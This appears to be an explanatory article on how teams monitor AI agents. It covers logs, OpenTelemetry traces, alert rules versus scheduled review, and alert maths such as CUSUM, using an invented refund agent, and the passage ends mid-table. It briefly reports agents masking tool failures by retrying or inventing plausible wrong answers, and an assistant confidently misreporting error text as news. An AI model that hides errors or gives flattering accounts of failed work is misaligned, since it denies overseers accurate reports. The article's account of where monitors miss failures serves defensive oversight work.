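# Monitoring AI agents: which failures need an automatic alert and which can wait for a scheduled review

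## What an agent's logs record, and the two ways of watching them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as a database search, a payment service or a code editor. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and process documents, and they run too many to read every record of what the agents did. Instead, the people responsible for an agent watch it in two ways. Automatic alerts notify someone when the records meet a rule that the team wrote in advance. In a periodic review, someone reads a portion of the records, or of the agent's output, on a schedule. To decide which failures need an alert and which can wait for a review, a team first needs to know what the records contain and what they leave out.

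### One run of a refund agent

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, and it usually consists of a loop. A program sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request to call one of them. The program makes the call, adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or time.

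The example used throughout is an invented online shop whose customer-service agent can issue refunds. The agent runs 1,000 times a day, and on a normal day 20 of those runs (2%) end in a logged error, mostly because the payment service timed out or a customer gave an order number that does not exist.

In one of these runs, a customer writes that a $35 kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back. The same order also included a $140 coffee machine. The agent finds the order, checks that it falls within the return period, refunds $175 and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The shop keeps a structured log, meaning a log whose entries have named fields that a program can count and compare:

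| time | run_id | step | tool | status | tokens | cost | outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | r-0417 | 1 | (model) | ok | 1,200 | $0.012 | |
| 10:02:13 | r-0417 | 2 | find_orders | ok | 0 | 0 | |
| 10:02:14 | r-0417 | 3 | (model) | ok | 1,500 | $0.015 | |
| 10:02:16 | r-0417 | 4 | check_policy | ok | 0 | 0 | |
| 10:02:17 | r-0417 | 5 | (model) | ok | 1,900 | $0.019 | |
| 10:02:20 | r-0417 | 6 | issue_refund | ok | 0 | 0 | |
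| 10:02:22 | r-0417 | 7 | (model) | ok | 2,100 | $0.021 | completed |

The `time` field gives the moment each step began. `run_id` identifies the seven entries as parts of the same run, which is necessary because entries from many runs arrive interleaved at busy hours. `step` gives each entry's order within the run. `tool` names the tool, or marks a call to the model. `status` records whether the call returned without an error. `tokens` counts the pieces of text that the model read and wrote, and `cost` is that count multiplied by a flat price, invented for this example, of $10 per million tokens. The program fills in `outcome` only at the end, with "completed" if the agent produced a final reply and "error" if the run broke off.

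The shop has lost $140, although every value in the table is ordinary. At step 5 the model requested a refund of the order's total, $175, instead of the kettle's price. The payment service accepted that refund at step 6, so the "ok" there is correct. No field shows that $175 was the wrong amount.

Engineers knew about this gap before there were agents. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how the company monitors its services, counts a web request as an error if it returns the success code 200 with the wrong content, and adds that only end-to-end tests can detect this. Agents widen the gap because each step builds on the results of earlier ones. Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a guide from a vendor of monitoring software, describes a request that returned code 200 after 4.2 seconds. The agent had made five model calls. In the third, the model picked the wrong tool, which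 returned outdated information that the model then summarised accurately. This is the vendor's illustration, not a recorded incident, but nothing in it is unusual.

An agent can also hide an error. Sentry notes in a later guide that when a tool call fails, the agent may retry until the call works, or make up a plausible but incorrect answer. The shop's log would then show one "error" entry in the middle of a run whose outcome is "completed", and a rule that checks only outcomes would miss it.

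### Traces and the OpenTelemetry conventions

A flat table gives the order of the steps but not which of them took place inside which. For that, engineers use a trace, the linked record of the steps in one run: model calls, tool calls and handoffs from one agent to another. A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, with its start, its end and a reference to the span that contains it, so the spans form a tree. The refund run looks like this:

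```
invoke_agent refund-agent
├── chat model-x
├── execute_tool find_orders
├── chat model-x
├── execute_tool check_policy
├── chat model-x
├── execute_tool issue_refund
│   └── POST /refunds   (payment service)
└── chat model-x
```

If the refund agent had handed the customer over to a second agent, the tree would contain another `invoke_agent` span, with the second agent's model and tool calls beneath it.

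The names in the tree come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data and calls its agreed names "semantic conventions". In its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an `invoke_agent` span describes one invocation of an agent, and `execute_tool` is the operation name for a tool call. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span name for a model call combines the operation and the model. If an operation ends in an error, the span must include an `error.type` field, with a value such as "timeout".

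Two columns of the shop's log have direct counterparts in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of fields for generative AI: `gen_ai.tool.name` for the tool, and `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` for the token count. The list has no field for cost in money, which operators must work out from token counts and prices. It also has no plain field for whether the task came out right. The closest is `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label`, which can hold a verdict such as "pass" or "fail" once another program or a person has reached one. The texts of the messages are optional because they are likely to contain personal data, but without them the trace of the refund run would not mention the kettle.

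These conventions are widely used but unfinished. Boyu Wang (2026), writing for the vendor TrueFoundry in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them from its main collection to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August 2026 the repository was still labelled "Development" and had no official release. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice left at the old address, confirms that the project no longer maintains the pages there. Companies have adopted the conventions before an official release. Anthropic added OpenTelemetry trace export to its Claude Platform as a public beta in October 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*. A month later, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described a trial in which a team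 of agents writes the code that makes other software emit these fields, and engineers review the result.

Because the naming conventions are unfinished, field names can change and break alert rules. The field for the tokens a model writes used to be `gen_ai.usage.completion_tokens` and is now `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`. If the shop has a rule that fires when the sum of the old field passes a limit, that sum may be empty after an upgrade, and the rule won't fire however many tokens the agent uses. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing instrumentation not to switch versions by default, which protects old rules but leaves both sets of names in use. Vendors also add their own names. Sentry, for example, uses `gen_ai.request` for a model call, which isn't in the official list of operations. Boyu Wang advises teams to treat the fields they emit as a versioned interface and to test them.

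### What a detailed log can still leave out

Logging more might close the gap. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 and compares logging systems by where, what and how they log.

A system can record the run as a whole, individual calls to models and tools, or communication between agents and other components. The survey distinguishes several kinds of recorded information: the execution context (which agent, in what state); the inputs and results of each operation; runtime figures such as time, tokens and cost; any reasoning the agent put into words; and the permissions under which it acted. Most systems build the logging into the agent's own software. A smaller group intercepts traffic at a boundary, for example at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the operating system. Few systems do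 both. Interception can catch activity that the agent's software does not report, but someone then has to work out which agent and step it came from.

By this scheme the shop's log is thin. It covers the run and the individual calls and records runtime figures, but it omits inputs, results, reasoning and permissions. Adding the refund amount would let a program total the refunds by the hour. Adding permissions would show whether the agent was allowed to refund more than, say, $100 without a person's approval. Wang and colleagues find that existing systems record reasoning and permissions less consistently, because software can observe a tool call directly, whereas someone has to arrange for a reason or an authorisation to be logged. Missing reasoning is also hard to restore afterwards. One system in the survey, Watson, reconstructs it from the agent's inputs and outputs, but the reconstruction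 is an inference rather than a record of the agent's reasoning.

According to the survey, records from different sources can share a format without meaning the same thing. For example, a rule that counts "ok" entries in the shop's log combines two different results. An "ok" from `find_orders` means that the search ran, even if it found nothing, while an "ok" from `issue_refund` means that the payment service accepted an instruction.

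The survey's most important finding for monitoring is that even detailed logs may not contain enough evidence. Suppose the log of the refund run had included the customer's message, the order with its two prices, the amount refunded, and a sentence from the model about refunding the order. A careful reader could then find the mistake. But if the customer had lied about the kettle being broken, no log of the run could establish that, because the evidence is the kettle itself, which the customer has. Some failures become visible only when someone compares the log with an outside source, such as a returned parcel or a bank statement. Wang and colleagues base their finding on a comparison of mostly experimental designs, so it shows where evidence can be missing but not how often it is missing from the logs that companies keep.

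### Alerts, reviews and the words for their errors

Monitoring terms vary, and Google says even its own teams use them differently. Here, an alert is a message sent to a person, by ticket, email or pager, when the logs meet a rule. A page is an alert meant to interrupt a specific person immediately, even at night. Periodic review is a scheduled reading of logs or outputs that no alert has prompted. At the shop, someone might read 20 of the previous day's 1,000 runs each morning. A model can also do the reading. Sentry describes a daily task in which Anthropic's Claude reads a mix of failed and successful conversations and files tickets for what it finds. Alert rules can check every run, but only for conditions that a program can compute from the log fields. Periodic review can also find problems that no rule covers, if they occur in the runs that are read. The choice between alerts and review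 depends largely on how urgent the failure is and how disruptive an interruption would be.

Alert rules mostly detect anomalies, which are departures from the system's record of usual values, called the baseline. A failure occurs when the agent does not do what it should have done. Some anomalies are not failures. On the Monday after a holiday sale, for example, the shop's refunds and token count both triple because customers are returning more goods. A failure can also occur without an anomaly, as the kettle refund did. If the agent has refunded whole orders since its launch, overpayment is part of the baseline, and an anomaly will appear when someone fixes the fault and refunds drop.

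The 2% error rate also needs careful interpretation, because it counts only the runs that broke off in a way the software could register. It excludes anything that went wrong in the day's other 980 runs, including the kettle refund.

A silent failure is one whose error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. There may have been no signal, as with the kettle, or the signal may sit in a log that nobody opens. A missed failure is one for which no alert fired. A failure can be both, or only one. If no alert fires but an overcharged customer phones the shop and a clerk looks into it, the failure was missed but not silent. An alert sent to an abandoned mailbox leaves the failure silent, even though it was not missed. A false alarm is an alert that fires when there is no failure.

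Two ratios describe how well a set of alerts performs. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real failure. Recall is the share of real failures for which an alert fired. Say that in one month the refund agent has 25 separate failures, and that its rules fire 40 times, with 10 of those alerts each pointing to a different failure. Then

precision = 10 / 40 = 25%

recall = 10 / 25 = 40%

with 30 false alarms and 15 missed failures. A team can work out precision by following up each alert it receives. Recall is harder, because the 25 in the denominator includes failures that set off no alert, and someone has to find those by another route, such as a review, an audit or a customer's complaint. A team that only ever looks where its alerts point can know its precision exactly and have no idea of its recall.

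Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure until a responsible person learns of it. The kettle refund went out on a Tuesday at 10:02. If an accountant notices the mismatch on Friday at 15:02, the delay for that refund is 77 hours. But if the cause was a change to the agent's instructions on Monday at 9:02, the failure began then, so the delay is 102 hours and the faulty agent has handled about 4,250 runs. A daily review could have shortened the delay to about a day, but only if the morning's sample of 20 runs included a refund on an order with more than one item and the reviewer compared the prices.

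## Rules from operating experience: which failures deserve an alert

An alert helps only if someone learns of a failure sooner because of it. Before writing a rule, a team can therefore ask whether the people responsible would learn of the failure soon enough without an alert. This question, called the noticing test, comes from the experience of engineers who kept large websites running, so it needs some adapting for agents.

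### Ewaschuk's questions

The test goes back to Rob Ewaschuk's *My Philosophy on Alerting*, an essay in circulation by mid-2014. Ewaschuk, a Google engineer with seven years of on-call experience, listed the questions he asked whenever he wrote or reviewed a rule that might page someone. The first is whether the rule detects an "otherwise undetected condition" that is urgent, actionable, and already or imminently visible to users. The essay became the basis of the monitoring chapter in Google's book on running its services, and the chapter repeats the question almost word for word.

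"Otherwise undetected" can mean that no other rule detects the condition, since much of the essay is about keeping two rules from firing for the same problem. The noticing test uses a wider reading, in which a customer's phone call or a glance at a bank statement also counts as detection.

Long before websites existed, engineers sorted failures by whether anyone would notice them. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a 1978 guide that the U.S. Department of Defense sponsored, lists four kinds of scheduled maintenance task, one of which is an inspection for failures that have already happened but were not evident to the operating crew. For example, the crew won't notice that a backup pump has seized until the main pump stops. This inspection is the counterpart of a periodic review. In software, a rule can also check for a hidden failure continuously, so the team has to choose between the two.

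Ewaschuk's other questions help with that choice. Suppose the refund shop wants to page someone when the payment service rejects more than ten refunds in an hour. One question is whether the recipient will ever be able to ignore the page because the situation is harmless. They could during the payment service's planned maintenance, so the rule should skip those hours. Another is whether customers are definitely suffering. They aren't if the rejected refunds belong to test accounts, so the rule should filter those out. A third is whether the recipient can do anything, and whether it has to happen now. Paging a night clerk is useless if the clerk can neither reach the payment company nor switch off the agent. If the payment team has already received a page for the same outage, the shop's rule could wait a while and let them fix it.

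Google also asks whether a program could safely take the action instead. These rules are meant to protect people's attention, since Ewaschuk found that he could react to a page with urgency only a few times a day. For the same reason, Google advises against sending an alert merely because "something seems a bit weird", except in security audits of narrow parts of a system.

### Symptoms, causes and money that nobody misses

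Ewaschuk's main advice is to alert on symptoms, meaning what users experience, and not on most causes. If a database server goes down, users care only whether their searches fail. The team needs the symptom rule anyway, because causes that nobody has thought of can produce the same symptom. If it also adds a rule for the cause, one problem sets off two alerts, and the team has to tune both. The cause may not lead to the symptom at all, as when an engineer takes a server down to replace it while other servers do its work. At the shop, errors from the model provider are a cause. If the agent retries and every customer gets the right refund ten seconds later, nobody needs to be woken. Ewaschuk would still list the cause rules that are firing, one line each, at the bottom of any page about a symptom, to help the recipient find the fault.

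He allows exceptions where the symptom would come too late, as when a system runs out of storage or quota. He suggests paging someone when use is above 80% and the rest would run out within four hours at the last hour's rate, and opening a ticket when use is above 90% and the rest would last less than four days at the last day's rate. The refund agent's model calls cost about $67 a day. With a monthly budget of $2,500, the ticket would open when $250 was left, a little under four days' spending. With $500 left, the page would fire only if the calls were costing more than $125 an hour, about 45 times the usual rate, as they might if the agent were stuck in a loop.

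A second exception is a known cause whose effect is too small to show among ordinary errors. If 99.99% of requests succeed and a recurring event makes another 0.001% fail, a rule for the event itself can detect it when no symptom rule can. Ewaschuk also accepts rules deeper inside a system where the outermost layer doesn't show an important distinction, such as between slow card validation, which users tolerate, and slow browsing, which they don't.

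These rules measure harm by what users experience, which is not enough for the refund agent. A customer who receives $175 for a $35 kettle has no reason to phone the company. Prometheus' *Alerting*, the guidance for a widely used open-source monitoring system, builds on Ewaschuk's essay but also covers this case. It says teams should add a page for a failure that users can't see if it is severe enough to need a person, for example because the company is losing a lot of money. An agent that spends its owner's money or changes its owner's records can do much of its damage through failures that users can't see.

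Correctness is also hard to turn into a symptom rule, because the shop's log doesn't show whether a refund amount is wrong. The shop could instead run an end-to-end test every hour that places a test order for a kettle and a coffee machine, asks the agent to refund the kettle, and alerts someone if the refund isn't $35. If a changed instruction makes the agent refund every order in full, the next test will catch it. If the agent makes the mistake in only one run out of fifty, the hourly test will take about 50 hours on average to catch it.

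Some of Ewaschuk's colleagues later objected to the strict split between symptoms and causes. Davidovič and Beyer (2019), in *Reduce toil through better alerting*, sort alerts by how close the danger is. A reactive alert means a business goal is in immediate danger. A proactive alert warns of a coming problem, such as storage that will fill up in a week. An investigative alert reports an unusual state that may or may not matter, and can wait for business hours. Teams should get the reactive alerts right before adding the others, and if there are too many alerts, they should switch off the investigative ones first.

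Davidovič and Beyer also admit that teams have mostly based their alerts on opinion and conjecture. Most of the advice above has the same basis. Ewaschuk and Google describe what worked on large web services, but they don't compare teams that followed the rules with teams that didn't.

### The 50% remark, tickets and daily reports

Ewaschuk calls alerts that are less than 50% accurate "broken", and thinks that even a 10% share of false alarms deserves attention. The 50% threshold is twice the precision of the shop's example month. He gives no data for it, and it is best read as a rule of thumb from his experience on call. Davidovič and Beyer are more tolerant of false alarms. They think an alert calls for human judgement, and the person may decide that nothing is wrong. If a program could have made that decision, the alert would have been unnecessary.

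Adding alerts can reduce the number of failures that people act on. Google describes one case, involving the team behind Bigtable, an internal storage service. The team received emails when response times approached their target and pages when they exceeded it. Sorting through these alerts took so much time that the team often missed the few problems that affected users. It turned off the emails and temporarily relaxed the target, which gave the engineers time to fix the underlying faults. This is Google's account of its own experience, and it gives no figures.

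For problems that need attention soon but not immediately, Ewaschuk suggests tickets and daily reports. A rule can open a ticket, as long as repeated firings go into the same ticket. The team can also write slow-moving rules, such as "more than 1,000 very slow requests in the last day", and send a daily list of those that are firing. Both methods need a named person responsible for dealing with the result, or tickets may sit unopened for weeks. Ewaschuk warns against sending alerts only to a mailing list or chat channel, because people learn to ignore it, but makes an exception for the few days or weeks when the team is testing a new rule. Google also finds email alerts of little value and prefers a dashboard that shows all current minor problems.

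### Advice written for agents

Several named authors come close to using the noticing test to decide which agent failures should get an alert, but none appears to have done so. Applying the test to agents therefore extends a rule made for web services.

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system that he designed and runs. He recommends reviews in which someone asks "what could break that we would not notice?" Wu uses this version of the noticing test to look for unknown weaknesses, whereas Ewaschuk uses his question to judge a proposed rule.

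PagerDuty (2026), a company that sells alerting software, doubts whether alerts about the quality of an agent's answers should wake anyone. PagerDuty uses a language model to score its own agents' answers and sends an alert when the scores fall. The company's engineers point out that such an alert means only that something might be broken, and that a person usually can't fix a drop in relevance within fifteen minutes. The fix is a new prompt, a different model or an adjustment to the scoring. They add that low scores can also come from an outage in a service the agent depends on, which someone may be able to fix at once. PagerDuty therefore has another agent examine the traces first, an arrangement it also sells.

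*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts anomalies by type. It sends changes in speed or error rate to automated investigation, changes in the agent's behaviour to human review, and anything relevant to security to immediate escalation. But type is a poor guide to urgency. If the refund agent starts calling `issue_refund` twice per order, AWS would class that as unexpected tool use and leave it to a reviewer, while the shop loses money every hour.

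AWS also recommends baselines that software learns from two to four weeks of data and keeps updating. Google avoids systems that try to learn thresholds, except for simple rules that detect unexpected changes in user traffic. Their advice differs because Google wants pages that a tired person can understand, while AWS wants to catch slow drift that never crosses a fixed threshold. A team can use a learned baseline to add items to a review queue but not to page anyone.

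CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Prometheus, lists signals such as a session's cost compared with its rolling average, identical tool calls in a row, and the time an agent has waited for a person's approval. It advises teams to treat a sudden rise in cost as a likely bug. Most of these signals are causes in Ewaschuk's sense. They are useful for agents, and fall under his exception for quotas, because a loop can use up a budget long before any customer sees a symptom.

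### The test as a procedure

The procedure starts with one specific failure, such as "the agent refunds the same item twice". The team then answers four questions:

1. Would anyone notice without an alert? The answer should name a person and what they would see. "The accountant would see two payments to one card" is an answer, and "someone would spot it" is not.
2. How soon would that person notice, allowing for nights, weekends and holidays?
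3. How much harm would build up by then, in money, in customers affected, or in work that someone would have to undo?
4. Could a person who received an alert act in time? This includes waking up, understanding the problem and having the authority to stop the agent.

A failure deserves an alert if serious harm would build up before anyone noticed and a person could prevent most of it. If a response within a day is soon enough, the alert can be a ticket instead of a page. If harm builds up slowly, or nobody could fix the problem quickly, a scheduled review is enough.

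Some failures cause harm faster than a person can respond. If the agent enters a loop that pays out $10,000 an hour and someone acts on the alert after an hour, the shop has still lost $10,000. Deleting the customer database is worse, because all the harm happens at once. These failures need a hard limit, meaning a check in ordinary software that blocks the action before it happens. Requiring a person's approval for refunds over $100 would have stopped the $175 kettle refund, but it would also delay every legitimate refund for a $140 coffee machine.

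Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such checks in a simulation of airline customer service. The airline's booking tools accepted any well-formed instruction, including ones that its policy forbade. When the agent was GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive model, 78% of the observed failures left the database wrong without any tool error. The researchers added four checks that read the database before each change, rejected forbidden changes and gave the agent a reason. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave nearly the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test and treat its result as suggestive.

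The checks varied widely in precision. One, which tested whether a booking could be cancelled, fired 161 times and was right each time. Another had a precision of only 5%. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but a false block stops a legitimate action, so a team has to measure the precision of its limits as well. The checks added little in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the rules. Reddy and colleagues built the checks to let an action through if the check itself crashed. This avoids false blocks, but a broken check fails silently unless someone monitors it.

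### What an alert is worth in a year

A rough calculation can replace some of the guesswork about harm and delay. Without an alert, the shop learns of a failure when someone happens to notice it or when the next review finds it, whichever comes first. A failure is equally likely to start at any point between two reviews, so on average it waits half the interval for the next one. With an alert, the wait is the time until someone acts on it. Then

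yearly gain ≈ F × h × (min(N, T/2) − A)

where F is the number of such failures a year, h the harm per hour, N the hours until someone notices unaided, T the hours between reviews, and A the hours until someone acts on the alert. The formula assumes that every review catches the failure. It also exaggerates somewhat when N is close to T/2, because a review will sometimes come before the person notices. At N = T/2 the average wait is 3T/8, so the formula overstates it by a third.

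The team compares the gain with the cost of false alarms. For three invented failures of the refund agent, assume four occurrences a year, a weekly review (T = 168, so T/2 = 84) and $60 of staff time per false alarm:

| Failure | h | N | A | Yearly gain | False alarms a year before the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate refunds | $50 | never | 1 | 4 × 50 × (84 − 1) = $16,600 | 276 |
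| Worsening tone | $1 | never | 1 | 4 × 1 × (84 − 1) = $332 | 5 |
| Full stop | $500 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 × 500 × (0.5 − 0.25) = $500 | 8 |

An alert for duplicate refunds is worth having even if it raises a false alarm every week, which would cost 52 × $60 = $3,120 a year. A poor tone does so little harm per hour that more than five false alarms a year would cancel the gain from an alert. A program that scores politeness will probably produce more than that, so tone belongs in the weekly review. An agent that stops working entirely does the most harm per hour, but customers complain within thirty minutes and an alert saves only fifteen of those minutes, so it is worth having only if false alarms are rare.

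More frequent reviews make alerts less valuable. If the shop compared refunds with orders every day instead of every week, the gain from the duplicate-refund alert would fall to 4 × 50 × (12 − 1) = $2,200, less than its false alarms cost, but the shop would have to pay for the daily comparison. Alerts are more valuable when reviews miss failures, because each weekly review that overlooks the duplicates lets them continue for another 168 hours, which costs $8,400.

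The duplicate-refund case also conflicts with Ewaschuk's 50% remark. Four real failures and 52 false alarms give a precision of 4 / 56, or about 7%. By his standard the alert is broken, although the formula shows a profit of more than $13,000. The $60 covers the time spent on each false alarm but not the chance that it will lead the recipient to skim or ignore the next alert.

A ticket resolves most of this conflict. If someone handles it after 24 hours on average, the gain is 4 × 50 × (84 − 24) = $12,000 a year, still far above $3,120, and nobody is woken up. A page would add another $4,600 a year, but the shop can wait to decide whether that justifies 52 unnecessary interruptions until the rule is more precise. The shop might not need the alert at all, since a hard limit that rejects a second refund for the same item would prevent most duplicates.

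### Where the answers go wrong

N is the weakest input, because people overestimate what they would notice. Even a full stop can be overlooked. In one of Wu's incidents, the assistant sent empty replies to every message for 13 hours. It had written a note into a file with a special meaning for the surrounding software, which then removed the text of each reply. Setting N to 13 in the full-stop case raises the gain from $500 to $25,500. Wu's system serves one person, and a shop with 1,000 runs a day would hear from customers sooner, at least in the daytime. Even so, a mistaken N can change the answer more than any plausible error in the cost of false alarms. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It counts 36 verifiable public AI incidents, and no monitoring alert fired in 19 of them. These were mostly severe cases, so the share could differ for everyday failures.

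Agents make the overrating worse because they write fluently about results that are wrong. In Wu's system, an encoding bug filled a store of notes with error messages. The model that summarised the notes wrote a confident analysis of a "crisis" at the software platform Hugging Face. It sent this to the user as a routine digest, which even a person who reads every output could accept.

The errors can start in the tools. According to *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), 11 of 15 public research services accept requests with at least one kind of plausible mistake, such as a misnamed search filter, without reporting an error. In the paper's tests, an unguarded agent then gave a wrong answer 74.0% of the time. Attaching warnings to suspicious results helped little alone, because agents tended to give a number anyway. After a warning, wrong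 answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2% when a short instruction also allowed the answer "cannot be determined". In the noticing test, "the user would see it" is therefore a safe answer only when the user can check the output against something else.

F and h are guesses for any failure that hasn't happened yet, so it helps to work backwards from the cost to the value of F × h at which an alert pays for itself. With a weekly review, nobody noticing the failure unaided, A = 1 and weekly false alarms, that value is $3,120 / 83, or about $38. The estimate for duplicate refunds is 4 × $50 = $200, so it could be five times too high without changing the decision. The estimate for worsening tone is $4, which would have to be almost ten times higher to justify an alert. The formula is little help when a small change in the guesses would reverse the answer, as with the full stop.

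The procedure can't rank failures that nobody has listed. Wu compared his first 15 incidents with the automated checks in place before each one. The checks would not have fully prevented any of them, and 12 had causes in areas that no check had ever covered. This is a reason to keep some open-ended review, however good the alerts are.

A team can measure a rule's false alarms before letting it interrupt anyone. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, ran a new detector of false but plausible output in "shadow mode", recording its verdicts without paging anyone. Before reading the results, he set three conditions for letting it page: every recurring false alarm had to be fixed, the detector had to either make one confirmed catch or complete a clean trial period, and it had to cost almost nothing to run on quiet days. On the first run, the detector wrongly flagged a star rating that about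 ten sources repeated for legitimate reasons. He fixed the error, which would have recurred daily, and the next 26 days were quiet.

He then let the detector send pages, and it fired on none of the 12 days he recorded. Wu reports its precision as undefined because there were no alerts. A trial without alerts is weak evidence about rare failures, since a failure that occurs four times a year has only about a one-in-four chance of occurring during a 26-day trial. The lack of alerts doesn't rule out false alarms either. A rule that averages 42 false alarms a year, at random times, would still produce none in about one of every twenty 26-day trials. At $60 each, those 42 would cost the shop $2,520 a year, five times what the full-stop alert is worth.

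## Calculations: threshold, rate-of-change and missing-event alerts

Once a team decides that a failure needs an alert, it has to express the alert rule as a calculation over log fields. Most rules are one of three kinds. A threshold alert fires when a quantity crosses a fixed level. A rate-of-change alert fires when a quantity changes too much within a set time, whatever its level. A missing-event alert fires when an expected event has not happened in time.

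Most of the examples below use the refund agent's daily error rate, x_t, which is the percentage of runs on day t whose `outcome` is "error". It is normally 2%, but it varies by chance even when nothing is wrong. If each of n runs fails independently with probability p, the standard deviation of the rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.44 percentage points

so on about two days in three the rate lies between 1.6% and 2.4%. A useful rule has to ignore that scatter.

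### Fixed thresholds and forecasts

A threshold alert on the error rate fires when x_t ≥ L. With L at 10%, the rule looks like this:

```
errors = count(run_id where outcome = "error" and time in last 24 h)
runs   = count(run_id where outcome != ""     and time in last 24 h)
x      = 100 * errors / runs
if x >= 10: alert
```

Only a run's last entry has an `outcome`, so each run counts once. The rule needs no history, so it works from the first day. But a fault can do harm indefinitely without triggering an alert if the error rate stays below 10%.

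Teams often require the value to stay above the limit for several minutes before the alert fires, to filter out brief spikes. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in Google's workbook on running services, advises against this. The timer restarts whenever the value dips below the limit, so a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten never triggers an alert with a ten-minute wait. The wait is also the same for a total outage as for a marginal one.

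A forecast combines a level with a speed. If U_t is the amount used by time t, Q the quota, and w the period over which the team measures the current speed, then

time left = (Q − U_t) / ((U_t − U_{t−w}) / w)

Ewaschuk's two quota rules, applied to the refund agent's monthly budget for model calls, become:

```
used   = sum(cost where time in this month)
hourly = sum(cost where time in last 1 h)
daily  = sum(cost where time in last 24 h)
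left   = budget - used
if used > 0.8 * budget and left < 4 * hourly: page
if used > 0.9 * budget and left < 4 * daily:  open ticket
```

The condition on the level prevents a page for a short burst early in the month, but it also delays the page for a real fault. Suppose the agent has spent $1,000 of its $2,500 when it enters a loop that costs $150 an hour. The page goes out only when spending reaches 80% of the budget, six hours and forty minutes later, after the loop has wasted about $1,000. A threshold on hourly cost would have fired within the first hour, so the forecast protects the budget but detects loops poorly.

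### Comparisons with the recent past

The simplest rate-of-change alert compares today with yesterday, either as a difference or as a ratio:

x_t − x_{t−1} > D  or  x_t / x_{t−1} > R

Ratios are unreliable near zero. A rise from one failed run to four is a ratio of 4, but it may be chance. A difference is safer for the refund agent. The difference between two normal days has a standard deviation of 0.44 × √2 ≈ 0.63 points, so a limit of D = 1.9 points is about three standard deviations. The difference should exceed that limit by chance about once in three years.

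That estimate assumes that runs fail independently, which they often don't. An hour of problems in the payment service makes many runs fail on the same day. If the true standard deviation of the daily rate were 50% larger than estimated, the same alert would fire by chance about every seven weeks. A team should therefore calculate the standard deviation from recorded days and use the formula only as a lower bound.

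Quantities that vary with the time of day need to be compared with the same time in an earlier period. Yanco and Koss (2026), in *Anomaly detection using dynamic thresholds and two-year-long alerts in Cloud Monitoring*, give the example of an alert that fires when the value for the last five minutes falls below 70% of the value for the same five minutes a week earlier. They recommend watching for either rises or drops, but not both. If a rule compares each day with the one before, a drop in traffic today will make tomorrow's normal traffic look like a spike, and a rule that watches for both will send a second alert after the fault is over.

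Another method measures how far a value lies from a rolling mean, in standard deviations:

z_t = (x_t − m_t) / s_t

where m_t and s_t are the mean and standard deviation of the previous n days. An alert commonly fires when z_t is above 3 or below −3:

```
m = mean(x over previous 28 days)
s = standard_deviation(x over previous 28 days)
if abs(x_today - m) > 3 * s: alert
```

The limit adjusts to each quantity, so a team can use one rule for many agents without choosing a level for each. However, the rule can stop firing while a fault continues. If the error rate jumps to 6% and stays there, the rule fires for three days. By the fourth, the faulty days have raised the mean and standard deviation so much that 6% is within the limit.

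### Cumulative sums

A small, lasting rise is hard to find in any single day's value but easy to find in the total of many days. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps such a total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k), and the alert fires when S_t > H

Here μ is the normal level, which the team fixes in advance. The allowance k comes off every day's value, so that small chance excesses drain away instead of piling up, and the sum can't fall below zero. For the refund agent, with μ = 2, k = 0.25 and H = 2, all in percentage points, the rule is:

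```
S = max(0, S + x - 2.0 - 0.25)
if S > 2.0: alert
```

Teams usually set k to half the shift they want to detect quickly. A k of 0.25 is therefore meant to detect a lasting rise of half a point, which is slightly more than one standard deviation.

CUSUM comes from factory quality control, and statisticians have calculated its performance in detail. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares CUSUM with a plain limit at three standard deviations. The CUSUM uses k = ½ and H = 5, measured in standard deviations, and both methods are set up to detect rises and falls.

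| Lasting shift in the mean | Average samples until an alert, plain limit | Average samples until an alert, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| none (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than the plain limit and raises fewer false alarms. The plain limit detects large shifts slightly faster, so factories often run both. The shop's settings are close to the textbook's, which would be 0.22 and 2.2 points here. Since the shop watches only for rises, it should expect a false alarm about once every two years, again assuming that runs fail independently.

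### Four failures of the refund agent

The differences between the rules show up when the same failures go through all of them. The table ignores chance variation.

| Failure | Threshold at 10% | Day-on-day rise above 1.9 points | CUSUM, k = 0.25, H = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate jumps from 2% to 6% and stays there | never fires | fires on day 1, clears on day 2 | fires from day 1 |
| Error rate rises by 0.1 points a day | fires on day 80 | never fires | fires on day 9 |
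| Error rate is 15% from launch | fires from day 1 | never fires | depends on μ |
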